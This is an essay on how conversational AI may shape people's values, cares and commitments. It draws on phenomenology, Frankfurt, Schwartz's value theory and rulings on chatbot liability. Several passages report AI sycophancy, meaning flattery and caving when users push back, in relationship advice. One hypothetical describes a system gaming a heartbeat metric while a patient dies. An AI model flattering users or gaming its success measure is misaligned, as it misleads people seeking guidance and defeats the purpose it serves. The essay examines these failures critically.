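# How AI participation in social life may shape human values and commitments

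## What it means for AI to take part in social life and for values to change

Conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now take part in activities that used to happen only between people. They answer questions about health and money, draft messages to colleagues and relatives, keep lonely users company and arrange meetings. Philosophers, psychologists and some of the companies that build these systems have begun to ask whether this changes what people care about and what they commit to.

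AI could change people's values because people rarely enter a conversation with their priorities fully formed. In *The Intercepted Self*, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025) defend a "relational" view of the self, on which a person's preferences and interests form through dealings with parents, friends, teachers and colleagues. If that is right, anything that takes part in those dealings, including an AI system, can help shape those preferences and interests. On the rival view, each person has a stable core of interests, and an AI system would mostly help or hinder people in getting what they already wanted.

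### Preference, value, concern and commitment

Suppose a firm offers an employee, Ines, a promotion. The new job pays more and would keep her at the office until eight. Her father is ill, and she has been spending most evenings with him.

A preference is a ranking of options, usually inferred from what a person chooses. If Ines takes the job, an economist would infer that she ranks the promotion with fewer evenings above her present life. A smaller raise or a worse week for her father could easily reverse that preference without changing anything else about her.

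In a survey, Ines might say that loyalty and achievement matter to her. Those are values, general standards that she could apply just as well to a stranger's life. They are relevant to her decision, but neither settles it.

People care about particular things, such as a father who gets frightened after dark or a project at work that they built from nothing. In *Care at the Edge of Automation*, the philosopher B. Scot Rousse (2025) describes caring as what draws our attention and binds our lives to people, places and projects. This account builds on Martin Heidegger's use of "care" to mean being involved in a world where some things matter and others do not.

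A commitment is a stand that a person keeps over time and has to answer for. Ines told her brother that she would take the weekdays if he took the weekends. On a given Tuesday she may much prefer to stay home, but go anyway. If she stops going, her brother can ask why, and "I preferred not to" won't be a good enough answer.

These can change separately. Ines could go on rating family above career in every survey while she gradually stops thinking about her father's evenings. A chatbot that compared the two salaries might change only her preference. If it described the evenings as "caregiver burden", she might begin to see them differently, and if it drafted a kind message to her brother ending the arrangement, it would affect her commitment. So it matters what an experiment on AI influence has measured. A questionnaire measures values and a record of choices measures preferences, but neither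 shows whether Ines still turns up for her father in March.

### How a language model acquires an outlook

These AI systems run on language models, which begin as programs that predict text. Developers collect an enormous amount of writing and cut it into short pieces, each a word or part of a word. Given the start of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every piece that might come next. The training procedure compares this prediction with the actual next piece and adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make that piece slightly more probable. After trillions of these corrections, the model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it has no consistent manner yet and will continue a cruel letter as readily as a kind one.

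Further training turns the model into an assistant. Developers first train it on sample conversations in which an assistant replies helpfully. Then the model produces pairs of answers to the same question, and a person picks the better answer in each pair. The developers use many such picks to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score r. In the standard version, the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))), so raters choose A about 73% of the time when it scores one point higher. Finally, the developers adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour.

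A model can also do the rating. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes such a round in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Claude received invented scenarios about relationships and wrote two responses to each. A separate copy of Claude graded how well the responses kept to the company's "constitution", a document on how Claude should behave.

The constitution is an attempt to plan a model's outlook, but much of that outlook forms without anyone planning it. Suppose raters compare two replies to Ines. One tells her to turn the promotion down. The other sympathises, sets out considerations on each side, reminds her to look after herself and suggests asking about flexible hours. If raters mostly pick the second, the model picks up its manner, along with some assumptions that no rater chose, such as that the decision is hers alone or that a clash of duties usually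 has a negotiated solution.

The example is invented, but Anthropic found a real unwanted tendency in its own model. It used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery, in conversations where users wanted personal guidance. The classifier detected sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall and in 25% of those about relationships, although the company had been trying to avoid it. Anthropic's explanation is that a model trained to be helpful and empathetic has difficulty staying neutral when it is given one side of a story and the user pushes back.

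### Tools, channels and participants

People use a tool for a purpose they already have, as when Ines runs a spelling checker over a letter. A channel selects what reaches people, as when a social media feed ranks posts that others wrote. A participant takes turns in an exchange. It answers, suggests, consoles or arranges something, and the person responds. The term "participant" describes this role and implies nothing about consciousness or understanding. The same model can fill all three roles within an hour, correcting Ines's spelling, choosing her news and then asking how her father is.

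Conversation also brought the technology to public notice. Boyd, in *Offloading Ourselves* (2026), the founding document of a council on AI ethics at the American Enterprise Institute, points out that OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, but AI became a popular subject only in 2022, when the company released a chatbot that anybody could talk to.

Since then, developers have been moving from systems that answer to systems that also act. An assistant with access to a user's calendar, email and location can suggest replies, book a table and ask questions when an instruction is unclear. Schiller and colleagues acknowledge that human secretaries have always done this, but they see a difference in that the AI assistant has no position of its own in life and exists only in relation to the user's position. A secretary has her own life to draw on, and might mention how things went with her own father.

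### How many people use AI, and for what

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users. The number of distinct people is probably lower. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026), the company's researchers have acknowledged that counting accounts and browser cookies can include the same person several times. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts the figure at more than 1 billion people. Six months after signing up, users send 50% more messages a day than they did at the start and have tried twice as many kinds of task, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

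The United States has good surveys of chatbot use. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026. Good Morning America reported that 49% of them had used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024. Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) found that 42% of adults use them to search for information and 38% of employed adults use them for tasks at work. Smaller shares use them for medical advice (20%), emotional support or advice (10%) and companionship (4%). Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) found that adults under 30 use chatbots for emotional support at twice the overall rate.

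A second survey, Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), found a much higher figure, with 27% of internet-using US adults turning to AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. Much of the gap is probably due to definitions. Newsday reported that the category also included people looking for entertainment, so the 27% is not the share of Americans with an AI companion. Still, 31% of the people in this group consider their chatbot a friend. Many also bring it decisions of the kind Ines faces. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) puts the share at 39% for career or education and 31% for family issues.

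Company logs count conversations instead of people, and the personal share looks smaller in them. Anthropic classed roughly 6% of about 639,000 Claude conversations from March and April 2026 as requests for personal guidance, where someone asks what they themselves should do. Health made up 27% of these, careers 26% and relationships 12%. In an earlier Anthropic study, companionship and roleplay together made up under 0.5% of conversations. These figures are compatible with the surveys, because someone who asks a chatbot thirty questions about spreadsheets and one about her marriage has used it for a personal matter but adds very little to the personal share of the logs.

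AI's part in group work is harder to measure. OpenAI finds that people are more than twice as likely at work as elsewhere to have ChatGPT carry out a task or produce something; outside work, they mostly ask for information. But OpenAI's comparison and Pew's question about tasks at work don't separate work done alone from work done with others, so they give little idea of how often an AI system takes part in group decisions.

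### Earlier technologies and value change

Technologies have changed values before. *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* (van de Poel and Kudina, 2022) explains how, drawing on the American pragmatist John Dewey. Dewey distinguished wanting something from judging it worth wanting. Values come from past judgments of this kind, and people use them as tools for judging new situations. A new technology can create what Dewey called an indeterminate situation, in which people feel that something is wrong but can't yet say what the problem is. They try applying the values they have. If these fit badly, people reinterpret them for the case at hand, which van de Poel and Kudina call value dynamism. If the new interpretation spreads to other cases, they call it value adaptation. Occasionally no existing value helps and a new one forms, as sustainability did, which they call value emergence.

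Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a built-in camera that came out in 2013, shows the process on a small scale. Google presented privacy as wearers' control over their own data. But people on a date with a wearer, or in the same gym locker room, couldn't tell whether the wearer was filming them. Some called Glass "the end of privacy as we know it". In the arguments that followed, people worked out other meanings of privacy, including the ordinary courtesy of not paying close attention to strangers.

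The "right to be forgotten" took longer to emerge. Early internet enthusiasts liked the idea that everything could be remembered forever. Then a teacher lost a job over an old photograph that showed alcohol, and people who had long since served their sentences found their crimes at the top of search results for their names. In 2014 Europe introduced a right to demand the removal of such material. Van de Poel and Kudina class this as value adaptation, but they concede that others could classify it differently, because a British law of 1974 already stopped some past convictions from counting against people. Across the field, the same history can often be described as either a new value or a new balance between old ones, and there is no way to measure which description is correct.

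In both cases people noticed that something was wrong and thought about it, but values may also shift without anyone noticing. Van de Poel and Kudina cite the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek for the view that technologies help shape moral perceptions and choices, including the values by which people judge the technology itself. Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores made a related point in *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), a book that also treats language as a way of coordinating commitments. They use the term "ontological design" for the idea that whoever designs a tool also designs ways of living for its users. Rousse illustrates this with the smartphone, which made telephoning more convenient but also kept its owners constantly connected, affecting how they find their way and where they look for company. Transport has similarly changed how people experience distance. Schiller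 and colleagues remark that a Parisian may feel closer to London than to towns on the French west coast that are equally far away.

### What may be different now

People unsettled by Google Glass worked through their concerns with one another, but someone unsettled by a chatbot can also do so with the chatbot itself. If Ines feels uneasy after sending that message to her brother, she can tell the chatbot that drafted it and get an interpretation within a minute, before she has spoken to anyone else. Van de Poel and Kudina focus on inquiries that people conduct together, so their account fits this case only loosely. Another account, *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change*, fits better because it gives more weight to individual experiences of ethical uncertainty.

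The system also adapts to the person, giving more relevant replies as it receives more of her context. Yet Schiller and colleagues observe that generated text tends towards an average that rarely reflects where a particular person stands. The details of a reply may be entirely about Ines, down to her commute and her father's medication, while its advice takes the same general form as everyone else's.

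And very many people consult the same system. None of these features is new, and even the combination has precedents. Priests have long advised individuals, fitted their counsel to them and worked from one doctrine across continents. But priests differ from one another and doctrine changes slowly, whereas a developer can alter a model's replies for all its users at once. After the training round on relationship scenarios, Claude Opus 4.7 showed half as much sycophancy in relationship guidance as Opus 4.6 in an Anthropic test that used real conversations where earlier versions had been sycophantic. The company cannot say how much of the drop came from the new training data, because other things also changed between the versions. "The same system" is a simplification, since several companies compete and users' own instructions vary the replies. Still, a slight bias in a popular model's advice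 would reach a great many families in the same few months, while an aunt's affects only one.

It is unclear whether such a lean would influence anyone. In 22% of the guidance conversations, users mentioned having sought support elsewhere, including from family, friends or professionals. Anthropic adds that it cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom these people would otherwise have asked.

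## How things come to matter: phenomenological accounts of care

People's concerns can change without them changing their minds, as when Ines gradually stops thinking about her father's evenings. Phenomenology, a branch of philosophy that describes how things appear in experience, is useful here because it deals with how things come to matter to a person before she has formed an opinion about them. Its central text on this subject is Heidegger's *Being and Time*, published in 1927.

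### Care as the structure of human existence

Heidegger calls the human being "Dasein", an ordinary German word for existence, and argues that care (*Sorge*) is the structure of that existence. In *Being and Time* he writes that merely looking at an object has the character of care just as much as political action or taking a rest, so by care he doesn't mean tenderness or worry. Someone who studies a beetle, runs for mayor or lies on a beach is occupied with something that matters to her. Heidegger finds three elements in care, which always occur together.

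In *Being and Time*, Heidegger uses "thrownness" to describe how people find themselves already in a definite world, among a definite range of things. Ines didn't choose her father, or to live twenty minutes from him when her brother lives two hours away, or to grow up in a family that shows love by visiting. By the time she thinks about the promotion, all this already influences her, and so does her mood. Heidegger holds that moods disclose how things matter.

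People also press into possibilities, which Heidegger calls "projection". The term covers much more than planning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Martin Heidegger* illustrates it with chess. A beginner knows where a bishop may move, while a stronger player looking at the same board responds to possibilities the beginner can't see, such as an attack building on the king's side. In her father's kitchen, Ines sees that he could still walk to the corner if someone went with him, and that she could be the sort of daughter who goes. She needn't have put either thought into words.

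Finally, people are absorbed in things and involved with others. In the encyclopedia's example, a fountain pen prompts its user to write, and so to turn to the paper, the desk and the chair. In the kitchen, the kettle, the pillbox and the sound of slow steps in the hall lead Ines from one action to the next. Nearness depends on this involvement too. Her father's flat across town may be nearer to her, in Heidegger's sense, than the flat next door, whose tenant she has never met.

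A chatbot can suggest possibilities Ines hadn't seen, such as a day centre or a paid carer, though it can't change her past or cure her father. It can also draw her attention to other things, as a table comparing two salaries would. If Heidegger is right, such changes affect what she cares about without her having to decide anything.

Heidegger offers no measurements and distinguishes his inquiry from psychology and anthropology. His account rests mainly on readers recognising their own experience in his descriptions, so it can indicate where an influence might enter a person's life, but not how large that influence would be.

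### Being-with and "the anyone"

Heidegger describes people as encountering others through things as well as face to face. A walker keeps to the edge of a field because it belongs to somebody. A book was bought at a certain shop or given by a certain friend, and even an unfamiliar boat on the shore is a sign of people who sail. Heidegger calls this constant orientation to other people "being-with".

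We also learn from other people what one does, such as visiting a sick parent or phoning before dropping in. Heidegger calls this shared stock of aims, norms and tastes *das Man*, which older translations render as "the they" and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy as "the anyone". Nobody in particular issued these norms, and few people could say when they learned them, but they determine how often a good daughter visits, what counts as neglect, and when her friends will start telling her that she is doing too much.

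The anyone makes life easier because most situations already come with a suitable response, so people are spared the responsibility of choosing one. The philosophers Taylor Carman and Stephan Käufer trace its pull to the need to coordinate with others, since it is hard to arrange anything with people who don't share your sense of what is normal. But the same ease leads to what Heidegger calls "idle talk", in which people can discuss anything without having made it their own. Ines could learn to talk fluently about boundaries and burnout without understanding any better what is happening between her and her father.

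Heidegger contrasts this everyday way of living with an "authentic" one, in which a person takes responsibility for her choices. She can still only take up possibilities that she inherits from a community, though she can do so in her own way. Heidegger doesn't believe that people have a true self hidden underneath the influence of others, so he isn't telling them to escape that influence to recover one.

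Many of Ines's concerns came from other people, so a chatbot that gives her a few more has not yet corrupted anything. A complaint about its influence would have to be that she can no longer make these concerns her own and answer for them.

The anyone is also where a chatbot could most obviously have an influence, because people often find out what one does by asking. Ines might be ashamed to ask her brother whether it is normal to resent a sick parent, or whether other people hire someone, but she can ask a chatbot at midnight. Since developers first train language models to continue human writing, the answer will probably resemble what people commonly say. In *The Metaphysics We Train*, Shakeri (2026) draws a looser parallel between the anyone and the way these models weigh all pieces of a text on one common scale, as an interpretation rather than a claim that the two are identical.

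A chatbot differs from the anyone in two ways. A company trains the chatbot and can revise its answers, whereas nobody controls the anyone. People also absorb many norms without discussing them. In *Language, Technology, & Care* (2025), Rousse quotes the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu on how a slight instruction like "stand up straight" can instil a whole ethic and political philosophy. A text chatbot has no part in the silence that falls when a son mentions that he hasn't been home since Christmas. It probably has the most influence on matters that people already settle by talking and the least on habits they pick up by living together.

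### Frankfurt on caring and the will

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt took a different approach to caring, starting from the observation that people have desires about their own desires. An addict may want a drug and also want not to want it. Frankfurt used these "higher-order" desires to explain what it is to care about something. A person who cares identifies with certain of her desires and stays invested in their object over time, so that harm to it is also a loss to her.

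Frankfurt didn't think that people simply choose what to care about. In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, Rousse (2026) recalls Frankfurt's example of Martin Luther, who said "Here I stand, I can do no other". Luther was physically able to recant, but because of what he cared about, he couldn't bring himself to will it.

Frankfurt finds caring in the structure of an individual's will, but Heidegger's *Being and Time* argues that care cannot be constructed from willing and wishing because both are rooted in care. Before Ines can want to be a patient daughter, patience with a frightened old man has to seem worthwhile to her. This happens in a world she shares with other people and did not set up.

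The disagreement affects how one would judge an AI system's influence. Suppose that after six months of talking things over with a chatbot, Ines visits once a week and is content. On Frankfurt's account, the question is whether she endorses the change. If she wants to be someone who wants this, it is hard for anyone else to object. On Heidegger's account, her endorsement depends on a sense of what matters that the same conversations may have altered. If she has come to see those evenings as "caregiver burden", she will naturally endorse having fewer of them. Frankfurt's test has the great advantage that someone could carry it out by asking her, but Heidegger's account gives a reason not to treat her answer as conclusive.

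### A world where some things matter more than others

Patricia Benner and Judith Wrubel brought this way of thinking into nursing with *The Primacy of Caring* (1989). They write that caring is essential to living in "a differentiated world", where some things matter and others matter less or not at all. In a passage Rousse quotes, they apply the word "caring" to romantic love, friendship, gardening, work and a nurse's concern for patients. They like the word because it joins thought, feeling and action. A nurse who cares about a patient will notice that he has left his breakfast, be troubled by it and go over to him. It would be artificial to split this response into a belief, an emotion and a choice.

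Their phrase also covers a problem that people tend to miss when they talk about "changing values". An influence might replace one concern with another, as when work crowds out family. It might also make things stand out less from one another, so that a person has plenty of options but isn't drawn much to any of them. Rousse thinks this kind of disengagement is the deeper danger in relying on AI.

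The philosopher John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn." He was writing about language, and argued that following what people say requires some understanding of what is at stake for them. Whether or not the remark applies to present systems, it highlights the human's stake in a conversation. When Ines asks a chatbot about her father, she has something to lose if the answer is bad.

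### Values as abstractions from caring

Rousse and the mathematician David Spivak use this tradition to question the notion of "human values". Rousse (2025) laid out the argument in a seminar talk, *Who Cares About Values?*, based on their work in progress. In Rousse's account, caring is something people do, such as tending to a garden or a friend and noticing what is needed. To state a value, people step back from this activity and name what seems important in it, in a form they can enter in a spreadsheet, compare and rank.

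Rousse grants that the result is useful for making plans and judging outcomes, but sees a problem when people forget that it is an abstraction and pursue it for its own sake. A dating app, for example, has users tick boxes for what they want in a partner and sorts people into types accordingly, though few people fall in love with someone for meeting a list of criteria. In a harsher example, Rousse says that Amazon's commitment to customer satisfaction has led to dangerous or humiliating conditions for workers.

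*Who cares about a computation?* (Spivak, 2026) offers a reason why a better statement of the value wouldn't solve this. To care about something is to see a possibility for it, such as a happy life for a child, and to stay faithful to that possibility beyond any particular measurement or goal. Suppose a hospital puts a computer in charge of a patient and defines success as a detectable heartbeat. The computer could meet this definition by installing a machine that makes heartbeat sounds while the patient dies. A person who cared would realise that the sounds no longer showed whether the patient was alive and would rush to check on him. She doesn't need a perfect definition of success, because she holds herself accountable to the patient and will revise any definition that turns out to be wrong for him.

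Rousse also traces the modern notion of "values" to the nineteenth century, citing the historian Gertrude Himmelfarb, who held that the word brought the assumption that moral ideas are subjective and relative. In this usage, a value is something a person has and can edit or delete as she sees fit.

Rousse and Spivak collaborate, so their agreement shouldn't count as two separate pieces of support. The sociologist Andrew Sayer, whose support is more independent, also describes people's relation to the world as one of concern. He argues that the habit of separating facts from values makes this relation harder to understand.

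Rousse goes further and calls values a "self-misunderstanding". That seems too strong, because abstractions can also change what people care about. A lecture may persuade someone that animal suffering matters, and a month later she may find that she can't walk past a butcher's window without seeing that suffering. Van de Poel and Kudina's account allows for influence in both directions. This objection doesn't rule out the more modest claim that people's stated values grow out of caring about particular things and lose their influence when the caring stops.

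The conclusion about AI requires only the modest claim. Rousse argues that people generate values in practice, as things come to matter to them and as they find words for these things, make commitments and act together. On this view, values are not fixed objects that engineers can elicit and encode. Conversational AI now takes part in those activities. The user values that a developer wants an assistant to serve can therefore change, and the assistant can contribute to the change.

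Suppose Ines tells an AI assistant in January that family comes first. It schedules her visits, drafts her messages to her father and settles the rota with her brother. By June, she might think of family as a set of obligations that run smoothly. Someone who compared the assistant's work only with what she said in January would conclude that it had served her values perfectly, and would miss this change in what family means to her.

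This reasoning shows that such an effect is possible, but not that it happens or that it is large when it does. Employers and relatives also take part in the practices where values form, yet most people's values change little when they start a new job or attend a family wedding.

### The case for values as stable traits

Many psychologists would dispute the claim that values are so fluid. Shalom Schwartz set out psychology's most influential theory of values in 1992. He defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, differ in importance and guide people's lives. His original version has ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism.

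Schwartz arranges values in a circle. Neighbouring values express compatible motives, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Achievement and power lie opposite benevolence and universalism, so people who care a lot about personal success tend to care less about the welfare of others. In one of his questionnaires, respondents read short descriptions of people and rate how similar each person is to themselves. Researchers usually subtract each respondent's average rating from their individual ratings, because the theory concerns priorities and some people give high ratings to everything.

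Researchers have found roughly this circle in dozens of countries, and adults' priorities tend to change slowly. Both findings count against the stronger version of Rousse's view. If values were only entries on a spreadsheet, it would be odd for people in such different societies to report the same pattern of conflicts. The slow change also suggests that a few conversations with a chatbot are unlikely to change such general values much.

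But a person's benevolence score can stay the same while what she does for her father changes a great deal. In 2003 Anat Bardi and Schwartz compared people's values with how often they behaved in matching ways. Tradition and stimulation were strongly related to behaviour, and benevolence only marginally. They suggested that norms might explain the difference. If everyone is under pressure to be helpful, people will help whether or not they rank helpfulness highly.

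That explanation comes close to Heidegger's. Norms about what one does can govern people's conduct more than the priorities they report. A chatbot that shifted the norm for how often grown children visit could thus change how people treat their parents without changing their questionnaire scores. The theory also allows that social life can shape values. Bardi and Schwartz argued in the 1990s that life under communist rule had shaped what Eastern Europeans considered important.

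The two approaches are therefore less opposed than they look. Schwartz's questionnaire gives good evidence about people's broad priorities, and Rousse's argument is about how those priorities grow out of caring about particular things.

### Caring about bad things

Care in this sense is morally neutral. Rousse notes that drug cartels care about their operation just as Médecins Sans Frontières cares about its own. This neutrality is uncomfortable given that Heidegger joined the Nazi Party in May 1933, though scholars still dispute what his membership implies about his philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Heidegger's authentic person chooses her projects without the illusion that, existentially speaking, one choice is better than another. People can't use such an account alone to decide which projects to avoid.

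A serious objection to using care as a standard for AI is that a chatbot which drew a lonely teenager into a violent movement might well give him more to care about than he had before. His world would become more differentiated, in Benner and Wrubel's sense, and he might take up commitments and keep them.

Rousse replies that care describes the structure of involvement and that ethical care needs further constraints: accountability, autonomy, reciprocity and non-domination. People who care responsibly also care about the ethical side of what they care about, and they remain answerable to the claims of others. This reply is sensible, but the constraints come from outside the account of care and look very much like values, since they are stated in general terms and apply to strangers. Rousse acknowledges that much more needs to be said.

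Spivak tries to find a standard within caring itself. Someone whose care rests on a false understanding of its object can't achieve what they seek. Hitler cared about a Germany without Jews, Spivak writes, but Jews were not holding Germany back, so succeeding in the project could not have brought about the flourishing he imagined. The argument works against projects that rest on a delusion but does little against a cartel that understands its business. Spivak also proposes that ethics is about which cares can coexist. That would rule out the cartel, but only by bringing in the claims of other people, as Rousse does.

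The phenomenological account could help someone see that Ines's concern for her father has faded. Whether this is a loss or a relief depends on other things, including what she owes him, what he wants from her, and whether she ever had a fair chance to say no.

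## Whether AI can make commitments of its own, and why that bears on its influence

Someone who asserts something becomes answerable for it. Other people expect him to defend it when challenged, to avoid contradicting it a minute later, and to take it back if it proves wrong. Suppose Ines's brother tells her on Sunday evening that their father has taken his tablets, but the next day she finds Sunday's compartment of the pillbox still full. He might explain that their father took them straight from the packet, or admit that he only assumed he had taken them, but he can't say that the words just came out. He has also staked some of his reputation on what he said. The forum essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* treats this stake as what a model's text lacks.

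A promise binds the speaker's future conduct. A man who tells a friend "I'll be there on Saturday" entitles her to complain if he isn't, whereas "I'm going to lose my temper" only predicts what he will do. In *Can Machines Be in Language?*, a 2024 column in Communications of the ACM, Rousse and the computer scientist Peter Denning argue that language models can't make promises. They grant that a model could keep records of agreements, but they think promising also requires common sense about what worries the other person, a bodily presence to carry out the promise, and emotional vulnerability to the damage that breaking it does.

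An AI assistant with access to a pharmacy account can now say that it will reorder a prescription on Thursday and then do so, even without a body. It is still unclear whether the assistant is making a promise when it says "I will" or only predicting its own behavior with unusual reliability.

### Rousse's conditions for answerability

Rousse (2026), in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, proposes four requirements a system would have to meet before anyone could hold it answerable for its claims. He calls them speculative and argues that current language models clearly fall short. Not all of his reasons apply equally well to the models of late 2026.

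Rousse begins with persistent commitment tracking. The system would have to store its assertions as positions it has taken, keep them between conversations, and be able to defend or withdraw them later. He objects that in standard deployments each new conversation starts fresh. That is no longer true of many assistants, which save notes and search earlier chats. If a chatbot told Ines in March that two of her father's medicines were safe together, it may well be able to retrieve that answer in June. However, the notes tend to concern the user, such as her working hours or her father's age, and seldom record what the system itself has claimed. Developers could fairly easily add a list of the assistant's own claims and undertakings. Agents that work for hours on one task often keep something similar, a plan that they update.

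Conflict detection means registering that new evidence clashes with one of these positions. Current models are good at this when both statements are in front of them, and would usually spot that a new leaflet contradicts the March answer. Rousse also requires the system to register that something it took to be true is now in doubt, which is more than checking text for consistency. It is hard to say what observation would show that a system does this, because one that only checked text could also catch such conflicts reliably and raise them unprompted.

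Rousse's most familiar complaint is about models' orientation toward truth. He writes that they are extraordinarily easy to push around and often give up a correct answer as soon as a user objects. He blames training on human feedback, which rewards deferring to the user. This reason has weakened. Anthropic halved sycophancy in relationship guidance between two versions of Claude, and developers now also train models on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, where agreeing with the user is not rewarded. But half the sycophancy remains, and a question like whether Ines visits her father enough has no checkable answer. Rousse could reply that a model trained to hold its ground is still only doing whatever scores well. But the same argument would imply that honest children are only doing whatever wins approval, since they also learn honesty partly through praise and blame.

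Rousse's last requirement is that the system change what it takes to be true because something has shown it was wrong. According to Rousse, a model that writes "You are right, I was mistaken" has produced a fitting response without withdrawing anything. Memory helps here too, up to a point. If Ines corrects the advice about the medicines, the correction can stay in her notes, but the model's internal numbers don't change, and someone else may get the same bad advice that night. Rousse also distinguishes being caused to change from revising for a reason. In people, revising for a reason is presumably also a causal process in the brain, so the distinction depends on what he thinks it involves beyond that process.

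His answer is a unified subject that owns its claims over time, and this is the strongest part of his case against current systems. Many copies of a model run at once. A developer can retrain it, roll it back or replace it, and the replacement may read notes that its predecessor left. It isn't obvious that the new model is bound by what the old one told Ines. When a new clerk takes over at the council, the previous clerk's promises still stand because the council made them. If a chatbot's words bind anyone in this way, they probably bind the company.

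### Whether chatbots assert anything

Philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot's statements are assertions. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* defends the sceptical claim in its title. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, take seriously the possibility that they are assertions. They point out that further training can give a model the function of informing people, whereas a bare text predictor only has the function of producing probable text. Chatbots also seem to do different things with words in different contexts. For example, users complain about a falsehood in an answer about medicines but not in a short story. Chatbots also produce defences, explanations and retractions when users challenge them, much as people do.

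But many theories require anyone who asserts something to understand what they are saying, be capable of beliefs and intentions, and keep track of what their listener knows. Williams and Bayne think that models partly meet some of these requirements. They cite a 2024 study by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found patterns in the internal activity of two language models that tracked whether a statement was true. When the researchers shifted the activity along those patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true statements as false. This suggests that the models have internal states that work somewhat like beliefs.

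Williams and Bayne conclude that chatbots are "proto-assertors". They compare chatbots with a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today. She is on the way to asserting that she went to the zoo, though she may not yet meet all the conditions for assertion. The comparison is attractive because it doesn't force a yes or no answer about whether chatbots can assert things. It also leaves open which of the missing abilities matter most. For influence on other people, the crucial one may be the ability to bear the consequences of a mistake.

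Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that assertion is a social practice governed by norms, so an asserter must be open to sanctions from the people it deals with. As Williams and Bayne explain the argument, this requires that listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Some trained models might meet the first two requirements. To show that these aren't enough, Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough people press a button to report wrong readings. It responds to criticism, but nobody would say that it had been punished. They suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something for a loss of credibility to be bad for it.

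*Assertion and Belief* (2026) reports an experiment on Moore's paradox, the oddity of saying "It's raining, but I don't believe it". The researchers had models judge what an invented speaker, Robin, could say in each of twelve situations, and compared the judgments with several possible rules. The best match was a rule that Robin may assert only what she believes, apart from cases like teasing or reading aloud. The models' judgments of a speaker therefore follow something close to the human norm. This doesn't settle whether the models are themselves subject to that norm, since one can judge others by a rule without being subject to it, as a football commentator does.

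### Speaking on a company's behalf

In *Words Without Consequence*, an essay for *The Atlantic*, MIT professor Deb Roy (2026) puts the worry about sanctions more broadly, describing language models as producing speech without a speaker who bears its consequences. In a passage that MIT News quotes, Roy argues that social sanction, legal penalty and loss of reputation all "presuppose a continuous agent whose future can be made worse" by what it says, and that there is no such agent in the case of a language model.

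Companies, however, do have futures that can get worse. The philosopher Philip Nickel suggested in 2013 that machines might speak as proxies. In his example, a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour is responsible for what she says. Butlin and Viebahn also accept that people can use AI systems to make assertions on their behalf. Williams and Bayne object that a general-purpose chatbot has no obvious equivalent of the father, because nobody at the company chose or endorsed the particular sentence Ines reads.

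Courts have readily found a responsible party in narrower cases. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's wrong information about bereavement fares, although the airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany rejected the defence that a medical practice's website chatbot, which had given false information, was a third party. The law firm MME (2026) adds that a company is responsible for its chatbot's false statements even if it programmed the chatbot correctly and trained it only on accurate data. The Hamm decision may not be final, since the court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, but Oxford Law Blogs describes other German courts reaching similar results under different laws.

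The practical argument for this approach is strong. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) warns that a company could otherwise honour its chatbot's statements only when that suited it. The company would also have a reason to replace doctors and lawyers with chatbots, because it would not be responsible for the chatbots' mistakes.

But the German ruling deals with misleading commercial statements, and a conversation may change what someone cares about without containing a false statement. If a chatbot tells Ines that it is reasonable to want her evenings back, a court has nothing to correct. If her brother said the same thing, she could hold him to it by asking whether he would still think so if the evenings were his. The company is liable for the chatbot's factual claims about medicines, at least in some courts, but nobody takes responsibility for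 its suggestions about how much a father should matter.

### Commitment without feeling

Perhaps a future system could stand behind such suggestions itself. Denning and Rousse rule this out in their column, writing that machines "do not and cannot care". Rousse's 2026 paper is less categorical and discusses a possibility raised by the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Peter Railton, that a system might have normative competence, the ability to recognise and respond to reasons and norms, without having any experiences. Such a system would be a moral agent that people could hold responsible for its actions, but it would not be a moral patient, meaning a being that can be wronged.

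Semler (2025) argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that an entity can act, have moral concepts, and understand and respond to moral reasons without being conscious, and that an entity with these capacities could be morally responsible. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, by a moral philosopher, offers some evidence that models are already competent at one kind of normative reasoning. It points to how well they decide which requests to answer and which to deflect, across millions of users, and calls them "preternaturally capable" at this kind of reasoning.

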